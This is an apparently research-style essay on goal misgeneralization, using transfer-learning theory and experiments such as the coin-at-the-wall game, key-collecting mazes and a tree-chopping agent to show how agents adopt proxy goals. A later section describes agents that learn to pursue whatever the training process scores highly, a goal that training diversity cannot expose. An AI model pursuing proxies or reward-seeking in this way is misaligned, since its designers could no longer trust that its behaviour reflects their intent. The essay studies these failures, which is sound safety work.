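Here λ* is the lowest sum of source and target error that any single classifier in the class can reach. A learner can estimate the source error and the distance without target labels, but not λ*. For the two foremen, the distance is zero because the apples are the same. Every yes-or-no rule is wrong about each apple for exactly one foreman, so its source and target errors sum to 1. λ* is therefore 1, and the bound gives no information.

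Zhao and colleagues also show that training can turn two compatible tasks into opposites. Their source inputs lie between −1 and 0, and the correct answer is "yes" on the right half. Their target inputs lie between 1 and 2, and the correct answer is "yes" on the left half. The rule "yes between −½ and 3/2" is correct for both. Many methods look for a representation that makes source and target inputs look alike while keeping the source error low. Shifting both intervals onto the one from 0 to 1 achieves this perfectly, but the two domains then require opposite answers at every point. Any classifier that uses this representation has source and target errors that add up to 1, so reducing the source error increases the target error.

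*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben David, Lu and colleagues, 2010) proves limits that apply to every algorithm without target labels. It considers the assumptions that the inputs are similar in the source and target domains, that one classifier does well on both, and that each input has the same label probabilities in both. If either of the first two is dropped, the remaining two do not guarantee success. The paper also describes pairs of problems that look identical to the learner, where giving more weight to source examples that resemble the target inputs helps greatly in one and does great harm in the other.

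Stronger assumptions do not always help. *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David and Urner, 2012) describes very favourable cases in which the number of examples needed still grows without limit as the set of possible inputs grows. In one of these cases, according to *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020), a single labelled target example would have been enough. But the 2012 paper also identifies settings where unlabelled target inputs provably help and can make up most of a large sample.

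How informative unlabelled inputs are depends partly on whether the label causes the input, as a disease causes symptoms, or the input causes the label (Ha and Chen, 2025, *When few labeled target data suffice*). If a disease starts to produce different symptoms, the change can be detected in undiagnosed patients. But if the input causes the label, new inputs alone can't show how the labels now depend on them. Even when the label causes the input, Ha and Chen still use some target labels, in proportion to the number of ways the domains can differ, and they note that without any there is no straightforward way to detect a failure.

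Unlabelled inputs usually don't help identify an agent's reward, because the reward is computed from the state and does not cause it. Looking at more apples will not tell the picker what the foreman wants done with them. A sign reading "cider" would, but it is a description of the task, not another unlabelled input. The transfer theorem also assumes that all tasks have the same input distribution, so a new task's unlabelled inputs carry no information about its head.

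### Does a shared representation settle the head?

Another reply starts from the observation that separately trained models often learn similar features. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) suggests this happens because fewer representations are good enough for many tasks than for a few. If training on more tasks narrows the options in this way, an agent may have little freedom to go wrong.

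Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, tested the idea on small networks that answered geometric questions about 5,075 real cities without ever seeing their coordinates. Networks trained on a single kind of question developed quite different internal maps. The maps of networks trained on two or three kinds had a similarity of about 0.85, where 1 is a perfect match, even when the networks had no kind of question in common.

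Park then took a network trained on all seven kinds and taught it about 100 invented cities. When it learned about them mainly through questions about distance, it could use them only for distance. Learning through questions about angle carried over to the other kinds. A good shared map therefore did not ensure that the network could use new cities for every kind of question.

Researchers disagree about how far representations converge in larger models. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) corrected the similarity scores for chance and found that models still agreed about which inputs are close neighbours, but it found little evidence that their overall geometry was converging. In *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), Shi, Han and colleagues traced part of that result to the correction itself, which can remove a real trend when researchers compare only the best-matching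 layers. They consider overall convergence an open question.

The dispute matters for the transfer bound but not for the two-task argument, which already assumes a perfect representation. The scores depend only on how a model's features for different inputs relate to one another, so two agents could match perfectly on every score even if one had the head α and the other had −α.

### What if new tasks are typical?

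The reply that tasks are not adversarial is strongest as a claim about averages. *On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Dong, Liu and Mao, 2025) assumes that problems come from a known distribution and measures a learner by its average target error over them. It derives the best possible learner and proves that no learner's average error can fall below a limit that depends on how uncertain the target labels remain after the learner has seen the data. The source and target share one labelling rule in this setting, but the source data show the rule only where source inputs occur, so some uncertainty can remain even with unlimited data.

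The same reasoning applies to the foremen. If 5 per cent of them want soft fruit, the best a picker can do without labels is to pick firm fruit everywhere. The average error is then 5 per cent, and the average regret is a tenth of what a coin toss would give. That is a useful guarantee, and the two-task argument does not contradict it. But all the errors fall in 5 per cent of the orchards, where the picker is wrong about every apple.

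The learner can estimate the 5 per cent if the training tasks are random draws from the same supply as the new one. After 100 tasks in which every foreman wanted firm fruit, it can be 95 per cent confident that at most about 3 per cent of foremen in that supply want soft fruit. Like the 1/√t term in the bound of Maurer and colleagues, this estimate depends on the number of tasks and does not improve with more apples per task. It also does not cover an orchard from outside that supply, such as one where the fruit reddens a month before it ripens.

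## Which kind of diversity separates the intended goal from a proxy?

If red apples had been ripe in every orchard where a picker had worked, the picker could still pick unripe fruit in an orchard where apples redden early, even after working for a hundred foremen with different standards. A picker who had worked for only one foreman might do well there if a few of that foreman's trees had also reddened early and the foreman had rejected their hard, red apples.

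Researchers use "diversity" for two kinds of variation, which we can call head diversity and environment diversity. In the theory of Tripuraneni and colleagues, diverse tasks share their inputs and differ in their heads. In studies of goal misgeneralization, the reward usually stays the same while the environments differ in layout, object positions or dynamics.

The term "task diversity" sometimes covers both kinds. *Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning* (2026) introduces Banyan, a simulated world in which researchers can separately vary the map layout, the task structure and the particular instances of each structure. Increasing any of the three reduced the drop in performance when an agent moved to a new distribution of tasks. Over a sequence of new distributions, though, a little diversity helped learning and a lot hindered it. These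 results concern performance, which can drop because an agent lacks a skill or because it has the wrong goal.

### The coin and the wall

In the coin game that Langosco and colleagues used, the coin always lay at the far end of the level, next to a wall. A small model of the game needs only two features, c and w. For each possible move, c is +1 if the move leads towards the coin and −1 if it leads away, and w is defined the same way for the wall. Both values are equally common. The features agree except in a fraction a of the levels, where the designer has moved the coin. The reward is c in every level.

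Suppose a learner predicts the reward from the wall alone. Its squared error is zero where the features agree and (w − c)² = 4 where they disagree, so its mean squared error is 4a in training and 4 in new levels where the features always disagree. The error grows by a factor of 1/a. If a is 0.02, it grows from 0.08 to 4.

All the tasks here have the same head, with a weight of 1 on c and 0 on w. Head diversity is zero because no task uses the wall feature, but the training data still determine the goal. A linear predictor αc + βw is correct in levels where the features agree only if α + β = 1, and in levels where they disagree only if α − β = 1, so α = 1 and β = 0. If a is zero, the second condition no longer applies, and every predictor with α + β = 1 fits perfectly, including the one that uses only the wall.

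The diversity measure ν is zero here only if the new task can have any head. If every possible new task also rewards the coin, ν = 1 under Tripuraneni and colleagues' definition. Neither value depends on a, which determines whether the agent can learn the goal.

Suppose half of the tasks reward the coin and half reward the wall. The average squared weight on every direction is then 0.5, the highest possible with two features and heads of length one. But if a is zero, the coin and the wall always have the same value, so all the tasks have the same labels and the learner cannot tell the two features apart. The transfer theorem still holds, because confusing the coin with the wall adds no error on inputs from the training distribution.

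| Training tasks | Least weight on any direction | Levels where coin and wall disagree | Training error of the wall proxy on coin tasks | Its error where they always disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pay for the coin | 0 | 2% | 0.08 | 4 |
| All pay for the coin | 0 | none | 0 | 4 |
| Half pay for the coin, half for the wall | 0.5 | 2% | 0.08 | 4 |
| Half pay for the coin, half for the wall | 0.5 | none | 0 | 4 |

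Even when the data determine the goal, an agent may not learn it. A predictor that weighs the wall at least as heavily as the coin is off by at least 1 in every level where they disagree, so its training error is at least a, the fraction of such levels. A training error below a therefore rules out the proxy. This is a modest requirement when a = 0.02, but when a = 0.0001, training would have to continue until the error fell below 0.0001, even though the wall proxy is already right in 9,999 of 10,000 levels.

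### Covering many features at once

A real environment has many features, and the designer may not know which of them could serve as a proxy. The same calculation works for all of them together if the reward is a weighted sum of known features. Write φ(x) for the list of features and v* for the true weights, which are the same in training and deployment. Let S be the average of φφᵀ in training and T the same average in deployment. These matrices (the feature covariances, if the features average zero) record how much each feature varies and how closely features go together. A learner whose weights differ from v* by δ has

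training excess risk = δᵀSδ and deployment excess risk = δᵀTδ.

The largest possible ratio between them is

κ = max over δ of (δᵀTδ) / (δᵀSδ),

so the deployment excess risk is at most κ times the training excess risk. In the coin example, S has ones on the diagonal and 1 − 2a elsewhere, while T has ones on the diagonal and −1 elsewhere. The worst δ is (−1, 1), which replaces the coin with the wall, and κ = 1/a. If the features disagreed in only half of the deployment levels, κ would be half as large for a = 0.02, or 25 instead of 50. If some combination of features never varies in training but does in deployment, κ is infinite. The picker's twelve orchards are such a case, because colour minus ripeness was always zero.

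The bound requires both environments to share the same best weights. *Optimal Algorithms in Linear Regression under Covariate Shift* (2025) makes this assumption explicitly and also measures success by excess risk in the target domain. The assumption fails in the two-foremen example, where the rewards are opposites, and no amount of environment diversity would help the picker who has to work alone.

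A version of this ratio appeared early in transfer theory. *Few-Shot Learning via Learning the Representation, Provably* (Du, Hu and colleagues, 2020) requires the heads to be diverse and each training task's input covariance to be at least c times that of the new task. The resulting risk is proportional to 1/c. For the coin and wall features, the largest valid c is exactly a. *Guarantees for Nonlinear Representation Learning* uses a product of head coverage and input coverage. In the coin example, the head factor is 1, because the old and new heads are identical, and the input factor is 1/a.

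The bounds in both papers require each training task's data to cover the new inputs, because each task has its own head to learn. When all environments share one reward, a learner can pool their data, and only the pooled data has to cover the new inputs. Moving the coin in a few environments can therefore determine the goal for all of them.

Shah and colleagues give an example in which the features are known exactly and the reward never changes. An assistant that books flights for a customer, Alice, learns how much weight she gives to cost, number of stops and whether the flight is at night. Her true weights are −1, −5 and −3. In both training examples, Alice chooses a non-stop night flight over alternatives with one stop. The weights +1, −5 and +2 predict both choices correctly, but an assistant with these weights then books an expensive night flight that is the worst option available. Repeating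 the two training choices would not reveal the mistake, but one choice between two non-stop daytime flights at different prices would show whether Alice prefers to pay more.

### Moving the coin

The coin experiment of Langosco and colleagues is the real counterpart of the two-feature model. They trained neural-network agents for 200 million steps on 100,000 automatically generated levels, with a coin worth 10 points always at the right-hand end. When they put the coin in random places, the agents usually ran past it to the end of the level. The obstacles and enemies varied across the training levels, which taught the agents to avoid them, but the coin was at the end of every level.

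They then trained a series of agents with the coin placed randomly in some share of the levels. They counted a run as a capability failure if the agent died or got stuck, and as goal misgeneralization if it missed the coin but reached the end. Placing the coin randomly in 2 per cent of levels was enough to greatly reduce goal misgeneralization, and larger shares reduced it further. With 2 per cent, an agent that ignored the coin would lose at most 2 per cent of the available reward, or 0.2 points per level on average, so a weak incentive can be enough.

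An agent that ignores the coin can still run into it by accident, so Langosco and colleagues also calculated how often an agent would miss an invisible coin. Agents trained without displaced coins missed the coin less often than this, which suggests they were not completely indifferent to it. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm and a network with memory, and found that their agent earned almost the same reward whether or not the coin was visible.

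In another experiment, Shah and colleagues varied the coin's position in every training level, but only within the last fifth of the level, and the agent then found coins anywhere. By the linear calculation, this should be hard. If coins are spread evenly, their mean squared distance from the end of the level is 25 times as large over the whole level as over the last fifth, so the error from assuming the coin is near the end could grow 25-fold. But the ratio κ describes the worst predictor with a given training error, and the trained network evidently did better than that.

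A maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues gave a less favourable result. A mouse trained to reach cheese that was always in the upper right corner still went to the corner when the cheese was moved. The researchers then trained other agents with the cheese placed at random in a region around the corner, using a larger region for each successive agent. Agents trained with larger regions did better, but they still used the corner as a proxy unless the region was quite large. The proxy persisted even though it was imperfect in most training levels, perhaps because going to the corner still brought the mouse close to the cheese.

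Langosco and colleagues did not test any share of displaced coins between zero and 2 per cent. Abdel Sadek and colleagues filled this gap in 2025 by testing shares of distinguishing environments from 0.001 to 10 per cent in three small grid worlds. The cheese was usually in a corner in one world and on a dish in another, and the third had keys and chests. With ordinary training on a fixed mixture of levels, agents pursued the proxy until the share reached about 10 per cent in the corner and keys worlds and about 1 per cent in the dish world. Much longer training lowered the threshold only slightly in the dish world. The paper's proposed remedy, minimax-regret training, makes the rare levels more frequent.

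The ratio κ can be used to compare how safe different shares are within one environment, but the point at which an agent switches to the intended goal also depends on the proxy, the network and the training algorithm. The 2 per cent that worked for the coin therefore does not apply in general.

### Scarce keys and missing monsters

A proxy can also be a useful step towards the reward. In the keys-and-chests maze of Langosco and colleagues, the agent earned reward only for opening chests and needed a key for each one. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. The test mazes had twice as many keys as chests. The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys it already owned, which the game displayed in a corner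 of the screen. Training on more varied mazes with the same ratio of keys to chests could not have taught the agent that a key can be worthless.

Shah and colleagues found a similar effect by changing only the length of the training episodes. Their gridworld was a 14 by 14 board with five monsters, five shields and five apples. An apple gave +1, and a collision with a monster gave −1 unless the agent had a shield, in which case the monster and the shield both disappeared. The best policy was to collect shields while monsters remained and apples once the monsters were gone.

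The researchers trained three kinds of agent, called train25, train100 and train200 after the number of steps in each training episode. They trained each kind ten times, discarded the best and worst runs, and tested each remaining agent on 100 episodes of 200 steps. Trained agents often destroyed all the monsters after the first 25 steps. The train25 agents then kept collecting shields they had no use for and ended up with fewer apples than the train200 agents. The train100 agents, which had experienced the board without monsters, behaved almost exactly like the train200 agents.

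The reward rule, the board and the monsters' behaviour were the same for all three. The train25 agents had eaten some apples during training and had never earned anything for picking up a shield, so they had some evidence against the proxy, but as in the coin model with a small a, it was too rare to matter much. They collected fewer shields than an agent that always preferred them would have, so their behaviour fell between the intended goal and the proxy, and a carried-over objective need not match either one exactly.

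In another gridworld of Shah and colleagues, the agent created the missing situation itself. It earned reward by chopping trees, which grew back faster when more of them were left. It learned continuously, with no separate test. At first it chopped so poorly that getting better at chopping always helped. Once it had become good at chopping, it cut down nearly everything and earned almost nothing for a long period before it learned restraint. When the researchers changed the rules so that an empty board could never recover, the agent drove the trees extinct. An agent that explores can supply its own environment diversity, but this one did so by cutting down the trees it depended on.

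Labelled examples can leave the same gap. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter language model, ten worked dialogues in which the computer asks for the value of each unknown in an arithmetic expression and then gives the answer. Every expression had exactly two unknowns. Gopher did well on expressions with one or three. When there were none, it still asked a question first, such as "What's 6?", although it had been instructed to answer once all the values were known. The ten examples fitted "ask for what you don't know" and "ask at least one question" equally well. New labels help choose between two goals only if they come from inputs where the goals call for different behaviour.

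### Two proxies in one network

The coin agent had an actor, which chose the moves, and a critic, which estimated how much reward would follow from each situation. Training adjusted the actor towards moves that turned out better than the critic's estimate. Both used features from the same network, so in transfer theory terms they were two heads on one representation.

Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's estimates on 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference, because the critic had learned to assign high value to the wall at the end.

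They then replaced the end wall with one the agent could walk through. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, so an actor seeking what the critic valued would have stayed there. Instead, the actor walked through all 114 times it reached the wall. Its behaviour fits the goal "move right" better than "go to the wall" or "get the coin".

The calculation with κ limits the error of a reward predictor, and it limits an agent's regret only if the agent acts on that predictor. In this network, a better critic might not have changed the actor's behaviour in new levels. Langosco and colleagues point out that a mismatch between actor and critic could cause goal misgeneralization even when the critic has learned the correct values.

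### Which proxy wins when the data are silent

When two features always agree in training, the choice between them depends on the learner's inductive bias, its tendency to prefer some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. Langosco and colleagues tested this by training an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random in a maze, so that colour and shape always went together. Given a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, the agent generalized by colour, going to the yellow gem 89 per cent of the time in 102 trials, not counting cases where the red line was in the way.

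Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, ran a much larger version and found mostly the opposite, with shape usually influencing the agents' choices more than colour did. Their 108 agents learned to reach an object of one colour and shape, such as a red cross, and some then learned a new goal in a second stage of training. Brown and Young tested each agent in 276 environments, each with a different pair of objects, for 100 episodes per pair. Both experiments used convolutional networks, a common type for images, so the kind of network alone does not determine which feature has more influence.

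Brown and Young gave every object a score for each agent, and the scores correctly predicted which of two objects the agent would reach more often in about 90 per cent of held-out pairs. Training history also affected preferences. An agent kept some of its attraction to features of its first goal after a second stage that did not reward them. If both goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the agent's attraction to that feature, and the agent learned less about the new feature. Reversing the order of two such stages could change the final preferences considerably.

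Brown and Young also built a simple model that predicts these preferences from the training history alone. Each feature has its own learning speed, and training on one object raises the value of another in proportion to the features they share, weighted by learning speed. Suppose the learning speeds are 4 for shape and 1 for colour, and the model starts with no preferences and treats the features independently. After training on a red cross, a blue cross has 4/5 of the red cross's value and a red ring has 1/5. The training data determine only the total value of "red" plus "cross", and the learning speeds determine how that total is split between them.

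The full model has 57 parameters fitted to 298 agents, some of which had trained with distracting objects in the maze. When Brown and Young fitted it only to agents with one training stage, it still predicted the preferences of agents with two. This is encouraging for forecasting which proxy an agent will adopt, but they tested only one network design, one training algorithm and one kind of maze, with one training run per history. Forecasting the proxy also does not limit the loss from pursuing it, which can be as large as the new environments allow.

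### Why the experiments are not bounds

The experiments support the claim that environment diversity can correct a goal where variety in layouts alone did not. They don't show how badly an agent could behave in an untested environment, because each one measures average results over levels from a generator that the researchers wrote with a particular proxy in mind. After 114 passes through the wall in 114 attempts, we can be 95 per cent confident that the actor would stop at the wall less than about 2.6 per cent of the time, but only in levels produced in the same way. In the notation above, each experiment tests one direction δ, while κ has to cover every direction.

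The practical difficulty is the number of directions in which the training data may need to vary. Shah and colleagues argue that it is hard to anticipate all the relevant kinds of diversity before deployment, because so many features of the world stay fixed during training. One of their examples is a skin-lesion classifier that was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the photograph contained a ruler. This bias is easy to fix once someone has noticed the ruler, but adding photographs of more patients or more diseases would not remove it unless rulers also appeared beside harmless lesions.

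The experiments also don't show how common the failure is. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they designed many of their examples to produce it, and they call for work on what fraction of the features held fixed in training cause goal misgeneralization when they change. That estimate would help set priorities, but as an average it wouldn't show which features cause the failure.

### A proxy that moving the coin cannot expose

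Environment diversity removes only proxies that disagree with the reward somewhere in training. An agent might aim to do whatever the training process scores highly, and this goal never disagrees with the reward. In the coin game, such an agent collects every coin wherever the designer puts it, so a = 0 between "get the coin" and "get a high score" even if half of the coins are displaced. The two goals lead to different behavior only where the scoring is wrong or absent.

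Diversity might even favour this goal, because training across many environments reinforces a rule that works in all of them more than rules that work in only some. *Physics of RL*, an online essay, explores this in a toy model where an agent begins with some probability of reasoning about how to get reward. The lower that probability, the more diverse the training had to be for reward-seeking reasoning to dominate, but with enough diversity it dominated in every case the model covered. The required diversity plotted against the initial probability is close to a straight line on logarithmic scales.

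The essay calls this a hypothesis, and a toy model cannot show that large systems behave the same way. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) offers a way to check it, using a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common during reinforcement learning. If the hypothesis holds, moving more coins would make an agent better at collecting them and more likely to collect them for the score. To separate those two goals, a designer would need training environments where the score is wrong and some other signal shows the agent what the designer wanted.

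## Can a description of the new task replace labelled examples?

If two features sometimes disagree in training, an agent can learn which of them the reward follows. This is enough as long as the reward stays the same. When the reward changes from task to task, the agent also needs information about which reward applies now, as the example of the two foremen showed. Researchers have tried several ways of providing this information, and they call most of them "zero-shot", although some supply a lot of data about the new task.

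| What the agent receives | Where the new task's head comes from | Labels from the new task |
|---|---|---|
| The reward's weights | Someone supplies it | None |
| Rewards for a sample of states | The agent fits it to the sample | Up to thousands |
| Worked examples in a prompt | The agent fits it, using a procedure it learned in training | A few to dozens |
| An instruction or a picture of the goal | The agent translates the cue, using a mapping it learned in training | None |
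| Nothing | The agent keeps a head from training | None |

Labelled states and worked examples do not count as zero-shot in the sense used here.

### Supplying the reward's weights

*Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Barreto, Dabney and colleagues, 2016) studies an agent whose environment stays the same while the reward changes. It writes the reward for each step as a weighted sum φᵀw, where φ is a list of features of that step and w is the current task's weights. Here w is the task head, and its output is the reward.

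For each policy it has learned, the agent stores how much of each feature that policy will collect from any state and action, with later amounts discounted by a factor γ per step. These totals are the policy's successor features. A policy's return on a new task is a weighted sum of its successor features, using the new task's weights. For example, if a familiar route through an orchard yields 30 firm apples and 10 bruised ones, and a foreman pays 2 for each firm apple and deducts 1 for each bruised one, the picker can work out that the route is worth 50 without walking it again.

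In each state, the agent scores every action by the best return that any of its stored policies would earn after taking it, and takes the action with the highest score. Barreto and colleagues bound how far this falls short of the best policy for the new task:

regret ≤ 2/(1 − γ) · (φ_max · minⱼ ‖w − wⱼ‖ + ε)

Here the wⱼ are the weights of tasks the agent has already solved, φ_max is the greatest length of the feature vector φ, and ε is the largest error in the agent's estimates of its policies' returns.

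This bounds the regret of an agent that gets no feedback on the new task, but it requires a solved task close to the new one, which is much stricter than task diversity. Suppose φ_max and the length of w are both 1 and γ is 0.9, so that returns lie between −10 and 10. If ε is zero, a solved task at a distance of 0.1 limits the regret to 2. With five features, five tasks that each reward a different feature are perfectly diverse, but the agent would need more than 50,000 solved tasks to have one within 0.1 of every possible w. A task and its opposite are at a distance of 2, where the bound is 40 even though the regret can't exceed 20.

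The bound can also greatly overestimate regret. In one experiment, a simulated robot arm trained to reach 4 of 12 targets, with one feature for the distance to each target. The weights for each of the other eight targets were √2 away from those of all four training targets, so the bound exceeded any possible regret. Yet the arm got better at reaching the eight targets as it trained on the four. The researchers had helped by including the distances to the unseen targets among the features.

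The arm also received the correct w for each target, and the theorem takes w as given. In the other experiment, the rewards for objects in a maze changed 250 times, and the agent had to estimate w from the rewards it received, which is ordinary regression on labelled examples.

It is easy to extend the bound to an agent that has the wrong weights ŵ. Replacing w with ŵ changes any policy's return by at most φ_max·‖w − ŵ‖/(1 − γ). If we apply the theorem to the task that ŵ describes, and then allow for this change twice (once for the agent's policy and once for the best one), we get, for exact successor features,

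regret ≤ 2φ_max/(1 − γ) · (minⱼ ‖ŵ − wⱼ‖ + ‖ŵ − w‖).

The first distance is small if the agent is skilled at the task it has inferred, ŵ, and the second is small if ŵ is close to the right task, w. If the agent has already solved ŵ, the first distance is zero. But if ŵ is far from w, the agent may misgeneralize its goal, and more training on ŵ would not help.

### Labelling a sample of states

Another line of work learns the features instead of choosing them by hand. Its aim, as *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes it, is an agent that acts optimally for any reward function it receives at test time, without further training or planning. The leading method, forward-backward representations, trains on recorded movements through an environment without any rewards. It learns a forward function F and a backward function B such that F(s, a)ᵀB(s′)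 approximates how often the agent will later visit state s′ after taking action a in state s, relative to how common s′ is in the data. Multiplying by the reward r(s′) and averaging over the data gives the return:

return ≈ F(s, a)ᵀz, where z is the average of r(s′)·B(s′).

The method condenses the whole reward function into a short list of numbers, z. The agent learns a family of policies, one for each z, and selects one by computing z for the new reward. Training needs no rewards, but it must sample values of z, which act as its training tasks. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) therefore calls the method only "pseudo reward-free".

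In *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the new reward is given either as an explicit function, such as 1 at the goal and 0 everywhere else, or as up to 10,000 states with their rewards. An explicit function leaves no doubt about the goal, but an estimate of z from k labelled states has an error that shrinks like 1/√k. *Towards Robust Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) writes the reward that z implies for a state as B(s)ᵀE[BBᵀ]⁻¹z. This is the prediction of a linear regression of reward on the features B, so estimating z is equivalent to refitting a head, and the error shrinks at the same rate.

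Two rewards with the same z therefore produce the same policy, even if they differ in ways B cannot express. The labelled states also have to distinguish the candidate goals. If the coin is next to the wall in all 10,000 of them, the sample gives the same z for "get the coin" and "reach the wall".

In tests reported in *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?* (2022), forward-backward representations consistently did best. Successor features depended heavily on the choice of basic features, and only one way of constructing them worked reliably. They could fail even when the basic features were a sensible description of the state, such as the agent's coordinates, which makes sense because a reward for reaching one particular spot is not a weighted sum of coordinates.

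### Putting examples in the prompt

In in-context learning, a language model picks up a task from examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. When the task is linear, this amounts to refitting a head, because the model has to work out w from pairs of x and wᵀx and apply it to a new x. In the transfer theorems a researcher chooses the fitting procedure, but here the model learns it from its training tasks, and it may learn one that works only for tasks similar to those.

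In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025), Goddard, Smith and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of network used in language models, on linear tasks in ten dimensions with 50 examples per prompt. Every w had length one, and training used only vectors w within an angle φ of a fixed direction. Ten examples without noise determine w, so a model that refitted the head could handle any task. Models trained with φ below about 120° did well on new tasks from the training region and worse outside it. Above 120°, they did about equally well everywhere, though with noisy labels this change came at about 135°.

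In ten dimensions, most directions are nearly perpendicular to any given one, so the region within 120° of that direction contains about 94 per cent of all possible tasks, and the region within 135° about 99 per cent. The remaining tasks are still a test, since a task at 175° is 55° from the nearest training task in the 120° region. But the result does not show that training on a small part of the task space is enough.

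With short prompts, the narrowly trained models beat ordinary least squares on tasks from the region they were trained on, because they had learned what such tasks look like. But a learner that made optimal use of a narrow training distribution would give every task outside it zero probability. At best, it would treat such a task as a similar one from training, however many labels contradicted that. New labels therefore help only if training has left the learner able to respond to them.

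Goddard and colleagues also trained 480 models, varying the number of distinct training tasks from 4 to 2,048. Models trained on few tasks fitted only those tasks. Models trained on many tasks from a narrow region could learn new tasks from that region, but they could learn tasks from outside it only if the training tasks were both numerous and widely spread.

*The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* proves a sharper condition for a simplified transformer with one layer. If the training tasks come from several low-dimensional subspaces, the best such model can learn any task in their span, meaning any weighted combination of the training directions. If the new tasks tilt out of that span by an angle θ, then however long the prompt, the average squared error stays at

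q·sin²θ + σ²,

where q is the dimension of the span and σ² is the noise in the labels. Always predicting zero would give q + σ². At 30°, the model therefore never recovers a quarter of the signal.

Even a 15° region spans all ten dimensions, yet the models Goddard and colleagues trained on that region did not generalize outside it. One likely reason is that the theorem concerns the best possible weights of a simpler network. Another is that the theorem's training tasks come from distributions centred on zero, so each task is as likely as its opposite, whereas a region narrower than 90° never contains both a task and its opposite. Neither the span nor the diversity measure ν reflects this difference.

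### From an instruction to a goal

An instruction provides no labels, so the agent needs a mapping from task cues to heads. Barreto and colleagues note that w could be computed directly from what the agent observes, before it sees any reward. The agent learns this mapping from its training tasks, and we can calculate how far it extends.

Suppose that a list of numbers ψ describes each cue, and that the correct head is a linear function of ψ, namely Wψ for some matrix W. The agent has learned Ŵ instead. Write D for Ŵ − W, so that the agent's head for training task j is off by Dψⱼ, and let e² be the average squared length of this error over the training tasks. Let ρ be the smallest eigenvalue of the average of ψψᵀ over the training tasks. This is the average squared size of the cues in the direction along which they vary least, so e² is at least ρ‖D‖². For a new cue ψ₀ it follows that

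error in the new head = ‖Dψ₀‖ ≤ ‖ψ₀‖ · e/√ρ.

ρ plays the same role for cues as ν does for heads, and a good ν does not imply a good ρ. For example, each cue can be described by the numbers (1, colour, object), where colour is 1 for red and −1 for blue, and object is 1 for a coin and −1 for a wall. A head lists the weights on reaching the coin and reaching the wall. The agent trains on "red coin" and "blue wall".

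| Instruction | Cue | Correct head | Head if the agent goes by object | Head if it goes by colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Red coin" (training) | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| "Blue wall" (training) | (1, −1, −1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| "Blue coin" (new) | (1, −1, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| "Red wall" (possible extra task) | (1, 1, −1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |

The two training heads are as diverse as possible, and the colour rule and the object rule both have zero training error. But colour and object always change together in training, so ρ is zero and the bound is infinite. On "blue coin", an agent that follows colour goes to the wall, and it may be very good at getting there. The linear mapping with the smallest weights would produce the head (½, ½), which rewards the coin and the wall equally.

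Adding "red wall" to the training tasks rules out the colour rule. The cue for "blue coin" equals the cues for "red coin" plus "blue wall" minus "red wall", so the new head's error is the same combination of the three training errors. If the three tasks are equally common, ρ is ⅓ and the length of the new cue is √3, so the new head's error is at most 3e. If "red wall" makes up only 1 per cent of the training tasks, the bound rises to about 10e.

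This condition adds to the need for varied environments. Suppose the coin and the wall disagree in a fraction a of training levels, and the three tasks are equally common. The excess risk on "blue coin" in levels where they disagree can then be up to 9/a times the average excess risk in training. For a = 0.02, this factor is 450, the product of 9 from the cues and 50 from the environments.

One proposal for preventing goal misgeneralization is to give the agent instructions in natural language. It treats rewards as a poor language for communicating tasks, because a single number per step conveys so little of what the designer wants that several tasks fit the same rewards. Natural language can express more distinctions, and people find it easier to use, so an agent that receives instructions should confuse fewer tasks.

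The proposal measures the expressiveness of a language by its entropy, the average information content of its messages. But synonyms raise entropy without giving the agent more information about the task. The relevant quantity is the agent's remaining uncertainty about the task after it receives the instruction, which depends on what it has learned to do with the words. "Blue coin" is clear to an English speaker but ambiguous to an agent trained only on red coins and blue walls.

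An agent built on a large language model has the advantage of good cue features, because words for colours and objects occur in almost every combination in ordinary text. It still has to learn from its training tasks which heads go with those features, and if colour always predicted the right behaviour in those tasks, both rules would fit them.

### Instructions that resemble the old ones

If the new task and its instruction are drawn at random from the same distribution as the training tasks, we can treat the instruction and input as one long input and the whole agent as one predictor. Standard generalization theory then bounds the agent's average error on new instruction-input pairs, without any labels from the new task. As in the bound of Maurer and colleagues, this requires many training tasks, because all the examples from one task share a single instruction.

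Like the other guarantees for typical tasks, this one allows complete failure on rare ones. It also does not count errors caused by an ambiguous instruction. If "pick for storage" means firm fruit to 95 per cent of foremen and soft fruit to the rest, the best single predictor has an average squared error of 0.19, on a scale where ignoring firmness gives an error of 1. Its excess risk is still zero, because no predictor that sees only this instruction can do better.

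Nor does the guarantee extend to instructions from outside the supply, such as a combination of words that never occurred together in training.

### New combinations of familiar parts

Handling such instructions is called compositional generalization, and the cue derivation includes a simple case of it. If the correct head depends on the colour and the object separately, an agent can work out all 100 combinations of ten colours and ten objects from as few as 19 well-chosen tasks. If it depends on the combination itself, so that "blue coin" could mean something that neither word suggests, the cue needs an extra feature for each combination and the agent has to train on all 100.

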